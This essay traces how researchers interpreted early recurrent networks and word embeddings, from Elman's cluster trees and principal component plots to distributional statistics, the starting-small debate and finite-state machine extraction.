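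Elman's best-known demonstration has a similar ambiguity. He replaced *man* with an invented word, *zog*, in a new set of sentences and ran them through the trained network without further learning. In the new tree, *zog* took *man*'s place. Elman compared this to how people guess an unfamiliar word's meaning from its context. But the weights from *zog*'s input unit had presumably never changed, because backpropagation does not adjust the outgoing weights of a unit that is always off. If so, *zog*'s place in the tree was due to the words that came before it.

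Elman wrote that the network's classes had to come from the statistics of which words occur together. He did not claim that the network understood them. He wrote that it had no information to connect them to the real world, and repeated James McClelland's joke that the task was like learning a language by listening to the radio. In another experiment in the same article, a network predicted the next letter in sentences without spaces. Its error was high at the start of each word and fell as the word went on, so a rise in error roughly marked a word boundary. Elman attributed this pattern to co-occurrence statistics too.

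### The same classes without a network

If the statistics contain the classes, an analyst can look for them there directly. Steven Finch and Nick Chater at the University of Edinburgh began publishing work of this kind in 1991. In *Bootstrapping Syntactic Categories* (1992), they used 40 million words from Usenet, a system of online discussion groups. They counted which words appeared around each of the 1,000 most common words. They included only the 150 most common neighbours, in four positions (two words before, one before, one after and two after), which gives 600 numbers per word. They then clustered the words by these numbers.

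A small example with invented counts shows how this works, and how much depends on the measure of similarity.

| Word | *the* before | *to* before | *the* after | *is* after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 60 | 2 | 6 | 32 |
| otter | 6 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| take | 3 | 52 | 44 | 1 |
| tease | 1 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

Clustering with the distance that Sejnowski and Rosenberg used would merge *otter* with *tease* first, although the two words have little in common except that both are rare. Their counts differ by 5, 5, 3 and 3, so the distance between them is the square root of 68, or 8.2. The distance from *otter* to *dog* is 61.5.

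Finch and Chater used rank correlation instead, which compares only the order of the counts. For both *dog* and *otter*, the highest count is for *the* before the word, followed by *is* after, *the* after and *to* before. Because the order is the same, the correlation is 1, as it is for *take* and *tease*. Between *dog* and *take*, the ranks in the four columns differ by 2, 3, 1 and 2. The squares of these differences add up to 18, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 18)/(4 × 15) = −0.8. It is also −0.8 for every other pairing of a noun with a verb. The analysis now merges *dog* with *otter* and *take* with *tease*, and joins the two pairs last.

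Finch and Chater ignored frequency partly because of a replacement test that linguists have long used, in which two words belong to the same class if one can stand in for the other. They required that if someone replaced each occurrence of a word in the text at random with one of two new words, the new words should come out as similar on their measure, even if one was much more common than the other. This is linguistic bias in the method of analysis, though it is mild and well supported. Their other reason was that rank correlation gave a hierarchy "in accord with linguistic orthodoxy", and choosing a measure because it gives the expected answer is closer to being ad hoc.

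On the real text, the method produced branches for nouns, adjectives, verbs, prepositions, pronouns, numbers and names of countries, among others. Finch and Chater named each branch after its most common category, and by that standard fewer than 5 per cent of the words were misplaced. They had first excluded a few items with no clear category, such as single letters and "edu", which makes the error rate slightly too low. Some of the detail is also less tidy, since the nearest neighbours of *three* include *black*, *old* and *white* as well as *four*, *five* and *six*. But the only linguistic knowledge involved was in choosing the measure and naming the branches.

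They then replaced each word with a code for its class and clustered short sequences of codes in the same way. The sequence determiner–noun, as in "the women", fell into a group with determiner–adjective–noun, and linguists would class both as noun phrases. They also grouped letters by the letters next to them. When they asked for two groups, the procedure separated vowels from consonants exactly. This division, the main one in NETtalk's tree, can therefore be found from spelling without any information about pronunciation.

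Usenet text differs from the speech children hear, so *Distributional Information and the Acquisition of Linguistic Categories* applies the method to adult speech in CHILDES, a collection of recorded conversations with children. This is a stronger demonstration that a learner could find its first word classes this way.

### Counting Elman's own sentences

Usenet text and Elman's generated sentences are very different, so similar trees from the two might be a coincidence. *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Chater and Conkey, 1992) made a direct comparison using Elman's small grammar. Chater and Conkey trained a network with the same number of hidden units as Elman's, averaged its hidden states for each current word, and clustered the averages. The clusters were worse than Elman's and separated nouns and verbs poorly. Their network also predicted less accurately,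 with an error of 0.2 compared with about 0.05 for Elman's.

They then sorted the same hidden states by the next word instead of the word just read. This time nouns and verbs separated well, and so did the different kinds of noun. The analyst's choice of how to sort the states, with no change to the network, turned a poor tree into a good one.

Chater and Conkey then calculated directly from the text, without the network, how likely each word was to follow each other word, and clustered the words by these probabilities. The tree was very similar to the poor one from the hidden states. This is more convincing than a match between two good trees, because any sensible method might separate nouns from verbs, but there is less reason for two unrelated methods to go wrong in the same way. They reported that their other ways of sorting the hidden states also had statistical counterparts, and concluded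 that the structure of the data, not the network, limited how good the clusters could be.

### Thornton's conclusion and Clark's hope

Thornton (1994) generalized from the Edinburgh work in *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*, arguing that cluster analyses like Elman's mainly reveal "something statistical about the environment in which the networks were trained" and little about the networks. He was too generous to the earlier experiments when he wrote that nobody had given NETtalk the distinction between consonants and vowels in advance, and that Elman's network had learned from raw English sentences. NETtalk's output code already contained the distinction, and Elman used a sentence generator. Both corrections strengthen Thornton's conclusion.

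Thornton was worried because philosophers had been hoping for more from cluster analysis. A competence theory, such as a generative grammar, describes what someone who has mastered a task knows, without saying how the mind carries it out. The philosopher Andy Clark says in *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* that such a theory picks out what a whole class of procedures have in common. Networks seemed to have only weights and nothing comparable to a competence theory, but Clark suggested in 1990 that a fully interpreted cluster analysis was "the nearest connectionist analogue to a classical competence theory". The three NETtalk networks fit this idea well, since their trees were similar even though their weights had nothing obvious in common.

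The Edinburgh results weaken Clark's suggestion less than Thornton feared. A competence theory is supposed to ignore the mechanism, so a table of word counts that yields the same tree is another member of the class of systems the theory describes. The tree has a different shortcoming: it contains word classes but doesn't show how they combine. A grammar specifies that a fragile noun can follow *smash*, whereas Elman's tree shows that *plate* and *glass* belong together but leaves the knowledge of where they can occur in the network's weights. Thornton allowed for this when he described the clusters as the terms of possible rules, and the hope was that further analyses could build on them.

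Thornton's own conclusion also needs qualifying, because a network learns a regularity in the text only through training, which can fail. When Chater and Conkey matched their network's tree to a particular set of probabilities, they found out which statistics the network had learned. Thornton partly accepts this, since he says that the match is a theory of what the network computes, though not of how it does so.

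Finch and Chater doubted how much statistical work Elman's network was doing, since simple counts produced equally good clusters. But the network also made predictions, which the counts can't do until someone adds a procedure for using them. Its outputs depended entirely on its hidden states, so some of the information in those states must have contributed to the predictions. The cluster tree cannot show whether the difference between nouns and verbs was part of that information. To find out, a researcher would have to change the part of the hidden state that encodes the difference and see whether the predictions changed.

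Hidden states also contain something that one row of counts per word leaves out. When Elman looked inside the branch for *boy*, he found that occurrences at the start of a sentence mostly grouped together, as did those at the end, and the branch for *girl* had the same arrangement. (His 1991 study of longer sentences depends much more heavily on this kind of context.)

### Deriving the geometry from the counts

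Since 2025, several papers have replaced Thornton's comparison of trees with mathematical derivations. Most of them concern word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program such as word2vec learns for each word from the words near it. If *P*ᵢⱼ is the probability that words *i* and *j* occur near each other, and *P*ᵢ and *P*ⱼ are the probabilities of each word alone, then the important quantity is

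*M*ᵢⱼ = (*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) / ½(*P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ).

This value is zero when two words occur together as often as expected by chance, and 1 when they do so three times as often. The embeddings that word2vec learns depend on the strongest patterns in the table of these values, so anyone who knows the table can predict how the words will be arranged.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, used this to explain trees much like Elman's. Suppose a co-occurrence table for *bird*, *fish*, *flower* and *tree* has a value of 1 for each word with itself, 0.4 for the two animals together and for the two plants together, and 0.1 for any animal with any plant. If the animals are scored +1 and the plants −1, multiplying the table by these scores gives *bird* 1 + 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.2. *Fish* also gets 1.2 and the plants get −1.2, so the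 pattern is the same but 1.2 times as large. If *bird* is instead scored +1, *fish* −1 and the plants 0, *bird* gets 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and this pattern shrinks to 0.6 of its size. A pattern with a larger multiplier spreads the words further apart in the embedding, so the division between animals and plants is wider than the division between birds and fish. This holds for any values, as long as words in the same branch occur together more often than words in different branches.

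Nava and Wyart proved this for larger trees and found the predicted arrangement in word2vec embeddings and in the output vectors of Gemma 2B, a language model from Google. They conclude that a hierarchy of concepts in a model does not have to come from a mechanism specific to hierarchies. The arrangement in the embeddings is real, but they chose which words to test using the hierarchy in WordNet, a database in which people have arranged English words by meaning.

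Earlier researchers had found that language models arrange the months in a circle. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) showed that how often two months occur together depends almost entirely on the interval between them, and proved that a co-occurrence table with this property produces a circle. They found the circle in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and inside a large language model. In embeddings of moderate size, it remained even when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months. They attribute this to the many other words that also vary with the time of year, which allow each month's position to be recovered from its other neighbours. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) give a related account of why *king* minus *man* plus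 *woman* comes out close to *queen*. That pattern persists even when the text contains none of the word pairs involved. Both results favour Finch and Chater's approach of comparing words by their neighbours, since it doesn't require the compared words to occur together.

*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) derives the arrangement of words and contexts for Elman's task from a table of which words follow which contexts. In its small example, words for animals fall on one side and words for plants on the other.

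These results support Thornton with proofs, where he had shown only a resemblance. But the proofs mostly apply to simple models that give each word one fixed position. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) studies how real language models change their representations from layer to layer. Much of that change happens through attention, which adds information from other words in the text to a word's representation. The paper finds that the average effect of attention over a whole corpus correlates strongly with co-occurrence statistics, and it separates this average from what the model computes in a particular context. Elman's main tree was a similar average. Thornton's conclusion fits such averages well, but they leave out how the network's processing differs from sentence to sentence.

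## Elman's grammar network and the limits he acknowledged

In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, Elman (1991) asked whether a network could keep track of grammatical relations as a sentence went along, and how it would represent them internally. Earlier analyses of hidden states had found word classes and family relationships, which he called static. An average over all occurrences of *window* can show that it is a noun, but not whether it is a subject or an object, because that changes from sentence to sentence. Elman's examples were "The rock broke the window", where it is the object, and "The window broke", where it is the subject.

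Some networks of the 1980s already handled such relations, but their designers gave them output units for roles such as agent (the one who acts) and patient (the one acted on). Elman objected that this design presupposes agent and patient are the right categories. It also leaves open where the training signal would come from, since nobody tells a child which noun is the agent. And a fixed set of role units runs out when a sentence has several clauses, each with its own agent. People's limits are less rigid. They struggle with "the cat the dog the mouse saw chased ran away" but do better with "the planet the astronomer the university hired saw exploded", which has the same structure, because they know what astronomers and universities do.

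Elman instead restricted the network's inputs and targets to things a learner can observe, such as the next word. Any grammatical analysis would then develop in the hidden units because it helped with prediction. He wrote that such a model "need not depend on preexisting preconceptions" about what the analysis should look like, and might even give linguists new ideas. He also favored prediction because children seem to receive few corrections, and the actual next word provides a kind of correction when a learner predicts the wrong one.

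### A small English with relative clauses

Elman generated his training sentences from a phrase-structure grammar, which lists what each part of a sentence can consist of.

| Part | What it can consist of |
|---|---|
| Sentence | noun phrase + verb phrase + full stop |
| Noun phrase | a name, a noun, or a noun + relative clause |
| Verb phrase | a verb, with or without a noun phrase |
| Relative clause | *who* + noun phrase + verb phrase, or *who* + verb phrase |

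The nouns were *boy*, *girl*, *cat* and *dog*, their plurals, and the names *John* and *Mary*. There were six verbs, each with a singular and a plural form, and they had to agree with their subjects. *Chase* and *feed* always took an object, *see* and *hear* sometimes did, and *walk* and *live* never did. With *who* and the full stop, that makes 24 items, although Elman gave the total as 23.

A relative clause can contain a noun phrase, which can contain another relative clause, so the grammar allows sentences like "boys who girls who dogs chase see hear". Relative clauses also break the patterns that hold in simple sentences. In "dog who boys feed sees girl", the verb *sees* agrees with *dog*, although *boys* is closer. *Feed* has no object after it because its object, *dog*, comes earlier.

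As in 1990, each word had its own input unit, assigned at random, so nothing in the codes marked a word as a noun, a plural or a verb that needs an object. From the 26 input units (a few were spare), the signal passed through a layer of 10 units to 70 hidden units, then through another 10 to 26 output units. After each word, the network copied the 70 hidden activations into 70 context units, which fed back into the hidden layer along with the next word. Leaving out the small layers, the hidden state after word *t* is

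*h*ₜ = *f*(*Wx*ₜ + *Uh*ₜ₋₁ + *b*),

where *x*ₜ is the code for the current word, *h*ₜ₋₁ is the previous hidden state, *W* and *U* are tables of learned weights, *b* holds the thresholds and *f* squeezes each sum into the range from 0 to 1. Since *h*ₜ₋₁ depends on *h*ₜ₋₂, and so on, the state after the fifth word can still carry traces of the first. An earlier design by Michael Jordan fed back the outputs instead, whereas Elman's hidden units are free to store whatever information about earlier words helps with the next prediction.

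### Four rounds of training

In pilot runs, the network failed when it was trained on the full range of sentences from the start. Elman therefore divided the training into four phases, each with five passes through its own set of 10,000 sentences. The first phase had no relative clauses. The share of sentences with at least one rose to 25, 50 and then 75 per cent in the next three phases. The average sentence length rose from about 3.5 to 6 items, counting the full stop, and the longest sentences had 16.

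He then froze the weights and tested the network on new sentences of the same kind as those in the last phase. As in his 1990 study, he compared the outputs with how often each word followed a given sentence beginning. The error was 0.177, compared with 12.45 before training and 1.92 for a network that activates every word equally. The average cosine between the two was 0.852, where 1 would be perfect. Elman (1993), in *Learning and development in neural networks*, gives the same error and cosine for a network that went through a fifth phase of only complex sentences, so it isn't certain which training produced them.

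The cosine of 0.852 is also hard to interpret. Many long sentence beginnings occur only once in a set of generated sentences. After one of these, the observed frequencies give the word that happened to come next a probability of 1 and every other grammatical word a probability of 0. Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, trained similar networks on a language whose true probabilities they could calculate, and also estimated the probabilities by counting words in 250,000 sentences. The networks' predictions had a cosine of 0.992 with the true probabilities but only 0.929 with the counts. The counts themselves had a cosine of only 0.934 with the true probabilities. Elman's network may therefore have predicted better than his figure suggests.

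The network's predictions for particular sentences are easier to judge. After "boy", it activated singular verbs and "who". After "boy lives", it activated the full stop, and after "boy chases", it activated nouns. After "boys who Mary chases", it activated plural verbs, so it had retained the plural number of "boys" across a singular noun and a singular verb. It did not activate nouns there, although in simple sentences "chases" is always followed directly by an object.

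### How principal component analysis works

Elman said that cluster trees show a network's hidden states only indirectly and put little emphasis on how one state leads to another. He thought much of the grammatical knowledge lay in those transitions, so he wanted to watch the hidden state move as the network read a sentence. But a hidden state with 70 numbers is a point in 70-dimensional space, and in a distributed representation no single unit is likely to correspond to anything of interest.

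Principal component analysis replaces the 70 units with 70 new axes, each a weighted mixture of all the units. Elman ran the training sentences through the frozen network and saved the hidden state after every word. He then calculated the covariance matrix of these states, a table of how strongly each pair of units varies together, and its eigenvectors. The eigenvectors are the new axes, and each one's eigenvalue is the variance of the hidden states along it. The first component is the direction in which the states vary most. The second is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on down to the seventieth.

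An invented example with two units shows what this can reveal. The activations are measured from each unit's average.

| Latest word | Unit A | Unit B | A + B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| singular noun | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| plural noun | 2 | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| singular verb | −2 | −4 | −6 | 2 |
| plural verb | −4 | −2 | −6 | −2 |

Units A and B each have a variance of 10, and their covariance is 8. The first eigenvector is the direction in which A and B rise together, with an eigenvalue of 10 + 8 = 18. The second is the direction in which A rises as B falls, with an eigenvalue of 10 − 8 = 2. The first component therefore accounts for 90 per cent of the variance. It separates nouns from verbs, while the second component separates singular words from plural ones, which no threshold on either unit alone can do.

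Principal component analysis uses no grammatical labels, but a researcher still has to notice that the second component corresponds to grammatical number. A component with little variance may also encode an important grammatical distinction.

### Two sentences through the state space

Elman ran two sentences through the network that were not in its training data, "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy", and plotted the second component after each word. The two paths separated at the first word and stayed apart through the next three, "who boys chase", which are the same in both sentences. The paths came together at the main verb, after which the subject's number no longer mattered for any prediction.

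Staying apart for three words is weak evidence of learning, because any recurrent network, even one with random weights, keeps some trace of earlier words for a while. The paths' convergence is more convincing. The main verb is *chases* in one sentence and *chase* in the other, and different inputs would normally push the states apart. Yet the states converged at this verb, exactly when the information stopped being useful, which is hard to explain as a fading trace.

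He found other distinctions by plotting two components at once. When he plotted components 1 and 3 for "boy walks", "boy sees boy" and "boy chases boy", the subject nouns lay in the upper right and the object nouns below them, although *boy* has the same input code in both positions. The three verbs lay in different places depending on whether they took an object. Component 4 separated nouns from verbs.

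A plot of components 1 and 11 showed how the network represented relative clauses. "Boy chases boy" traced a path with a characteristic shape, and in "boy chases boy who chases boy" the relative clause repeated that shape, shifted left and slightly down. When the relative clause modified the subject instead, its path lay closer to the subject's position. A second relative clause inside the first shifted the path again, so position on the plot showed how deeply the current clause was embedded.

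In "boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy", nothing in the earlier clauses affects later predictions, so the network could have treated both relative clauses alike, but it represented them slightly differently. Elman concluded that these networks retain context even where their outputs don't depend on it. As with the cluster trees, a distinction visible in the plots may therefore play no part in the network's behaviour.

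Elman compared processing a sentence to opening a combination lock. Each number moves the lock into a new state, and its effect depends on the numbers entered before it. The open lock contains no copy of the numbers. Similarly, he suggested, words may be cues that move a listener from one mental state to the next, rather than blocks from which the listener builds a structure.

### The limits Elman named

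The shifts that marked the depth of a clause became unreliable after about three levels of embedding. This caused the most errors in sentences where one clause interrupts another, such as "boys who girls who dogs chase see hear", because the network needs to keep track of the earlier subjects to get the verbs right. It caused few errors where each new clause follows the last. People also have trouble with interrupted clauses, so the failure partly supports the model.

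Elman warned that principal component analysis might give an incomplete picture of the network. The analysis is linear, so it can find a property that varies along a straight line through the space, but the network applies a nonlinear function to its sums and may combine several components in ways that no single plot reveals. He had not tested whether the network could extend its knowledge to new kinds of noun phrase. His grammar had "barely scratched the surface" of real syntax and included no meanings. He added that listeners need not use the mechanism he found in the network.

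A later survey, *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), agrees that Elman's tests of generalisation were limited. But it traces several methods still in use to him, including plotting activations over time and projecting hidden states onto dimensions that match a grammatical property.

Elman also warned that when researchers say a network has learned rules implicitly, they often mean only that they can't work out what it is doing. In his view, they look at networks "through traditional lenses" and treat information in an unfamiliar form as hidden. He hoped that better analyses would supply a new vocabulary for describing networks' rules, which might look nothing like those in a grammar book.

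### What Elman still supplied

His own results did not produce that vocabulary. The properties he reported were the number of the subject, the objects a verb takes and the depth of a clause. Like the word classes he reported in 1990, these were all in the grammar he had written to generate the sentences. The network could have learned a different way to predict those sentences, but it could not have found a regularity in English that linguists had missed.

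The order of the training data depended on grammar too. To present simple sentences first, someone has to know which sentences contain a relative clause.

The analysis also relied on what Elman knew. He chose test sentences with nearly the same words so that the remaining differences would be grammatical. This is good experimental practice, but the plots can show only the differences he had thought to test. He also chose which components to display, and in 1993 he described looking at dimensions "chosen to illustrate the factor of interest". Seventy components can be paired in 2,415 ways, so someone searching for a plot that separates, say, main clauses from relative clauses has a good chance of finding one. Elman reported that the pattern for relative clauses held for all sentences of the same form, which makes it less likely that he found it through a lucky choice of components, but he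 did not say how many he looked at before settling on the eleventh.

In 1993 he also described two comparisons that bear on this worry. In the first, he ran the same sentences through the network before training, and the hidden states had "no discernible structure". This was an early untrained-network control, but a weak one, because his starting weights lay between −0.001 and 0.001, according to Rohde and Plaut. With weights that small, every hidden unit stays close to 0.5 whatever the word, so there would have been little structure to find. Random weights of normal size would have made a harder test.

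His other comparison is better. He plotted the hidden states of a network that had trained on the full range of sentences from the start and failed. Its states were noisier and lacked the successful network's sharp divisions by number, verb type and depth. Both networks learned from the same grammar, and he analyzed both in the same kind of way, so neither the grammar nor the method is enough to produce sharp divisions, and the successful network's training must have contributed something.

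### Was it necessary to start small?

Elman said he introduced the four phases because the network had failed without them, so they were ad hoc at that point. By 1993 he was looking for an independent justification. He acknowledged that starting with simple sentences was a poor model of childhood, because children hear all kinds of adult sentences from the beginning. However, children's memory and attention span do grow.

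So Elman gave another network the full range of sentences throughout and limited its memory instead. At first he reset the context units to 0.5 after every third or fourth word, which erased the network's record of earlier words. He lengthened the interval in stages, to four or five words, five or six, and six or seven, then stopped resetting the units. The first stage needed 12 passes through the data instead of five, but the final performance was as good as with staged sentences. This version also removes a linguistic assumption, since nobody has to sort the sentences by grammar when the short memory already restricts the network to short stretches of language.

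Elman explained that the sentences vary in word class, number, verb type and depth of embedding. When all four vary together from the start, the network settles on a solution that works fairly well but doesn't separate them. Simple sentences vary in only the first three. Once the network has learned those, its weights are in a region from which it can learn depth of embedding, and they tend to stay there because learning changes them only a little at a time.

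Douglas Rohde and David Plaut tried to reproduce the effect and found the opposite. They used six versions of a grammar very close to Elman's. One had only number agreement, as his did. The others added constraints on meaning. For example, only people could walk something, and what they walked had to be a dog. These versions differed in how often the constraints also linked a relative clause to the noun it described. For each version, some networks began with simple sentences, and others trained throughout on a set in which 75 per cent of the sentences were complex. Rohde and Plaut trained 20 networks per condition, 240 in all, and compared the best 16 in each.

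Starting with simple sentences was no better in any of the six versions, and it was worse overall. The disadvantage grew as constraints of meaning made the language more like English. Rohde and Plaut then looked for conditions that would favour starting with simple sentences and found one, a language in which every sentence was complex and nothing in a relative clause depended on the main clause, not even number. They reasoned that recurrent networks learn short-range patterns before longer ones anyway, so the training sentences don't need to be ordered to make this happen.

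The two studies' results may differ because they used different training settings. Rohde and Plaut had searched widely for settings that worked well, and their starting weights were up to a thousand times larger than Elman's. When they repeated the experiment with settings close to his, networks trained on complex sentences from the start still did better, with a squared error of 0.088 compared with 0.107. But both errors were far worse than the 0.0042 they got with their own settings. Elman's first networks probably failed because of how he trained them, not because the language was too hard. *On the effect of curriculum learning with developmental data for grammar acquisition* (2023) mentions another suggestion by Rohde and Plaut, that earlier studies had stopped training on complex sentences too soon.

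Rohde and Plaut (1999), in *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, found that limited memory was also unnecessary. They concluded more broadly that children may not need inborn grammatical knowledge to make up for the lack of corrections. Gary Marcus (1999) disputed this in a short reply with the same main title. He objected that they had simulated "a tiny fragment of a simplified version of English" and had not compared the network's errors with children's. He also argued that a network that learns only from what it hears has no principled way to distinguish a rare sentence from an ungrammatical one.

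Rohde (2004) defended the general approach in a later debate, in *Learnability, stochastic input, and connectionist networks*. He wrote that if sentences occur with stable probabilities, a learner can assume that a structure it has not met for a long time is either ungrammatical or too rare to matter. This reasonably explains how a learner could manage without corrections, but it means accepting Marcus's point about the distinction between ungrammatical and rare structures. People do seem to draw this distinction, since they can recognise a very odd sentence as grammatical.

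Later work has not settled whether training order matters. In 2009 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues trained a language model first on text that contained only the 5,000 most common words, then on the 10,000 most common, and so on. A model trained in random order did better at first, but the staged model finished with a lower error. *What is the Best Sequence Length for BABYLM?* (2025) cites starting small as a motive for both staged training and short stretches of text in the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on about as much language as a child encounters. It is fairly clear that Elman's setup needed staged training but similar networks did not, which strengthens his claim about what prediction alone can teach.

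### Steedman's comparison with taggers

Mark Steedman, a computational linguist who helped develop a rival theory of grammar, asked what such a network had learned. In *Connectionist Sentence Processing in Perspective* (1999), he compared simple recurrent networks with part-of-speech taggers. A tagger uses the few words around a word to decide its part of speech, such as whether *bear* is a noun or a verb. At the time, taggers got more than 95 per cent of words right, and nobody claimed that they contained a grammar. Choosing each word's most common class gets about 91 per cent right. A parser goes further and works out which words belong together.

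Steedman's example was "Put the block in the box on the table". The block may already be in the box and have to go on the table, or it may have to go into a box that is on the table. Both readings have the same sequence of nouns, verbs and prepositions, so a perfect tagger could not tell them apart. Steedman thought the same was true of Elman's type of network. He therefore rejected the suggestion, which he attributed to a 1995 paper by Elman, that the path a sentence traces through the state space could be its meaning. *Connectionist and Symbolic Representations of Language*, a later encyclopedia article by Steedman, adds that a meaning must support inference, and that these paths don't seem to.

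He conceded that the networks can generalise to new sentences and, with enough hidden units, can handle relative clauses up to some depth. He also conceded that they can predict where readers slow down. People hesitate at *by* in "The cop arrested by the detective was guilty", because cops usually do the arresting, and hesitate less when the sentence begins with "The crook". A recurrent network by Whitney Tabor and Michael Tanenhaus matched such reading times well without building any structure.

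Steedman did not accept that people therefore do the same. He calculated that a tagger with 97 per cent accuracy makes a mistake in more than half of newspaper sentences of average length, about 23.5 words. He also cited experiments, some his own, in which mentioning one policeman or several beforehand changed how people read the ambiguous part of the sentence. Word frequencies learned over years can't easily explain an effect that depends on the previous sentence.

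Elman's results answer part of the comparison with taggers. In "boys who boys chase chase boy", a tagger that looks back only two or three words has lost the first noun by the time it reaches the main verb, but Elman's network still had information about it. An ordinary tagger also gives *boy* the same tag as subject and as object. But Steedman had allowed for longer memories. He claimed that the networks approximate finite-state machines, which have a fixed number of states and so can follow embedded clauses only to a limited depth. The decline in the network's performance after three levels of embedding fits that description.

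Morten Christiansen (1994) had argued a few years earlier, in *Infinite Languages, Finite Minds*, that this might be enough. Nobody produces or understands sentences of unlimited depth, so he proposed that finite recurrent networks could explain what people do. He thought critics should ask whether connectionist models account for the data that led linguists to propose rules, not whether the models contain the rules. Steedman replied that people's limits might have other causes, such as a small memory in a mind that does use a full grammar. He also insisted that whatever device people use has to produce an interpretation.

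This last requirement is the hardest for Elman's network to meet, and the 1991 experiment could not have tested it. His language had no prepositions, and a relative clause always described the noun just before it, so no sentence was structurally ambiguous. Next-word prediction also does little to train a network to choose between structures, since much the same words can follow "Put the block in the box on the table" on either reading. Steedman's finite-state description is easier to check. It implies that researchers should be able to extract a finite-state machine from a trained network, and several groups had already begun to do this.

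## Finite-state machines extracted from recurrent networks

If a recurrent network approximates a finite-state machine, as Steedman claimed, someone should be able to write the machine down. Elman described hidden states in grammatical terms, such as subject and number, but the states of a finite-state machine need no names, only a table showing how one leads to another. A later review, *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, argues that such machines allow a deeper analysis than "other, more or less ad hoc methods".

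A finite-state machine reads a string one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. Its definition has five parts: an alphabet, a set of states, a start state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function that gives the next state for each pair of state and symbol. The machine accepts a string if it finishes in an accepting state. A language is regular if some machine of this kind accepts exactly its strings. This one accepts strings of 0s and 1s that never contain three 0s in a row:

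| State | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | B | A | yes |
| B | C | A | yes |
| C | D | A | yes |
| D | D | D | no |

The current state is all that the machine retains of the string so far. The strings 1011 and 01 both lead to state A, so the machine treats them identically from then on.

### Hidden states that keep extra history

In *Graded State Machines*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991) tested whether a simple recurrent network would develop such states. They generated strings from a small finite-state grammar with five different letters, which Reber had used in experiments on human learning. The same letter can occur at different points in this grammar. After the first X in TXX, the next letter must be X or S, but after the second it must be T or V. The network must therefore track its position in the grammar as well as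 the current letter.

A network with three hidden units was trained on 60,000 strings to predict each next letter. A letter counted as predicted if its output unit's activation was above 0.3. By this standard, the network accepted all 20,000 new grammatical strings. Of 130,000 random strings, it accepted exactly the 260 that were grammatical.

A cluster analysis grouped the hidden states by position in the grammar, regardless of the letter the network had just read. Within each group, the states were further divided by the path that led to them. Strings ending in VV and strings ending in PS arrive at the same final position, where only the end of the string can follow, but the network represented them slightly differently. In a network with 15 hidden units, only two positions had a single group. The others split according to the preceding letter, even though it was irrelevant to the prediction.

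This extra history can help when the task changes. The researchers trained another network on 21 strings of at most eight letters. It predicted P or V after TSSXXV, but it predicted only V after TSSSXXV, because continuing with P would have made the string too long. They called the networks "graded state machines" because a hidden state can record both what two histories have in common and how they differ. To extract a finite-state machine, an analyst has to decide which of these differences to ignore.

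### Dividing the hidden space into regions

In 1992, Giles, Miller and colleagues, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, used a procedure that makes this decision automatically. Their networks read strings of 0s and 1s and gave a yes-or-no answer at the end. The networks were "second-order", which means that each weight applies to the product of a hidden unit and an input unit:

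*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *g*(Σⱼₖ *w*ᵢⱼₖ *s*ⱼ(*t*) *x*ₖ(*t*)),

where *s* is the hidden state, *x* is the input and *g* squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Only one input unit is on at a time, so each symbol has its own table of weights leading from the current state to the next. This closely resembles a transition function, and Giles and colleagues chose it partly because it makes transitions easy to learn. The architecture therefore favoured finite-state solutions, although in preliminary tests ordinary recurrent networks yielded the same machines when they learned the task.

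Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe a method that divides the range of each of the network's *N* hidden units into *q* equal intervals, giving *q*ᴺ regions. The region containing the network's initial hidden state becomes the start state of the machine. From there, the program feeds in each symbol and records a transition to the region the hidden state moves to, adding that region as a new state if it has not been visited before. The program continues from the first hidden state that reached each region and ignores later hidden states that fall in the same region. It stops when every state has a transition for every symbol. States in which the output unit is above 0.5 are accepting.

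The last step, minimisation, merges two states if both lead to the same answer whatever symbols follow. In Omlin and Giles's example, a network with two hidden units has nine regions when *q* is 3. The program visits six of them, and minimisation reduces the result to the smallest machine that rejects strings with three 0s in a row.

Giles and colleagues also tried the method on a language they did not know. A program generated a random ten-state machine, which they said they did not look at, and they trained networks on 1,000 strings labelled by that machine. Three of the four networks learned the training strings. Two of these yielded the same ten-state machine, one of them at three different values of *q*. Other settings gave different machines, usually with more than 100 states. They correctly guessed that the smallest and most frequent machine was the right one. This avoids one weakness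 of Elman's analysis, since they could not have picked out the result by knowing what to look for.

Omlin and Giles measured the errors of 25 networks trained on 1,000 strings from a random ten-state machine. They extracted machines with *q* from 2 to 10 and kept those that classified all the training strings correctly.

| Test strings | Networks' errors | Smallest machines' errors | Other machines' errors |
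|---|---|---|---|
| all strings up to 15 symbols | 0.84% | 0.01% | 0.18% |
| 1,000 random strings of 100 symbols | 4.61% | 0.02% | 2.00% |
| 1,000 random strings of 1,000 symbols | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |

The smallest machines describe the language very well but the networks less well. If a network gets 4.6 per cent of the long strings wrong and its machine gets almost none wrong, the two must disagree on about 4.6 per cent of them. The extraction has removed the network's mistakes as well as the unneeded information it kept about earlier input.

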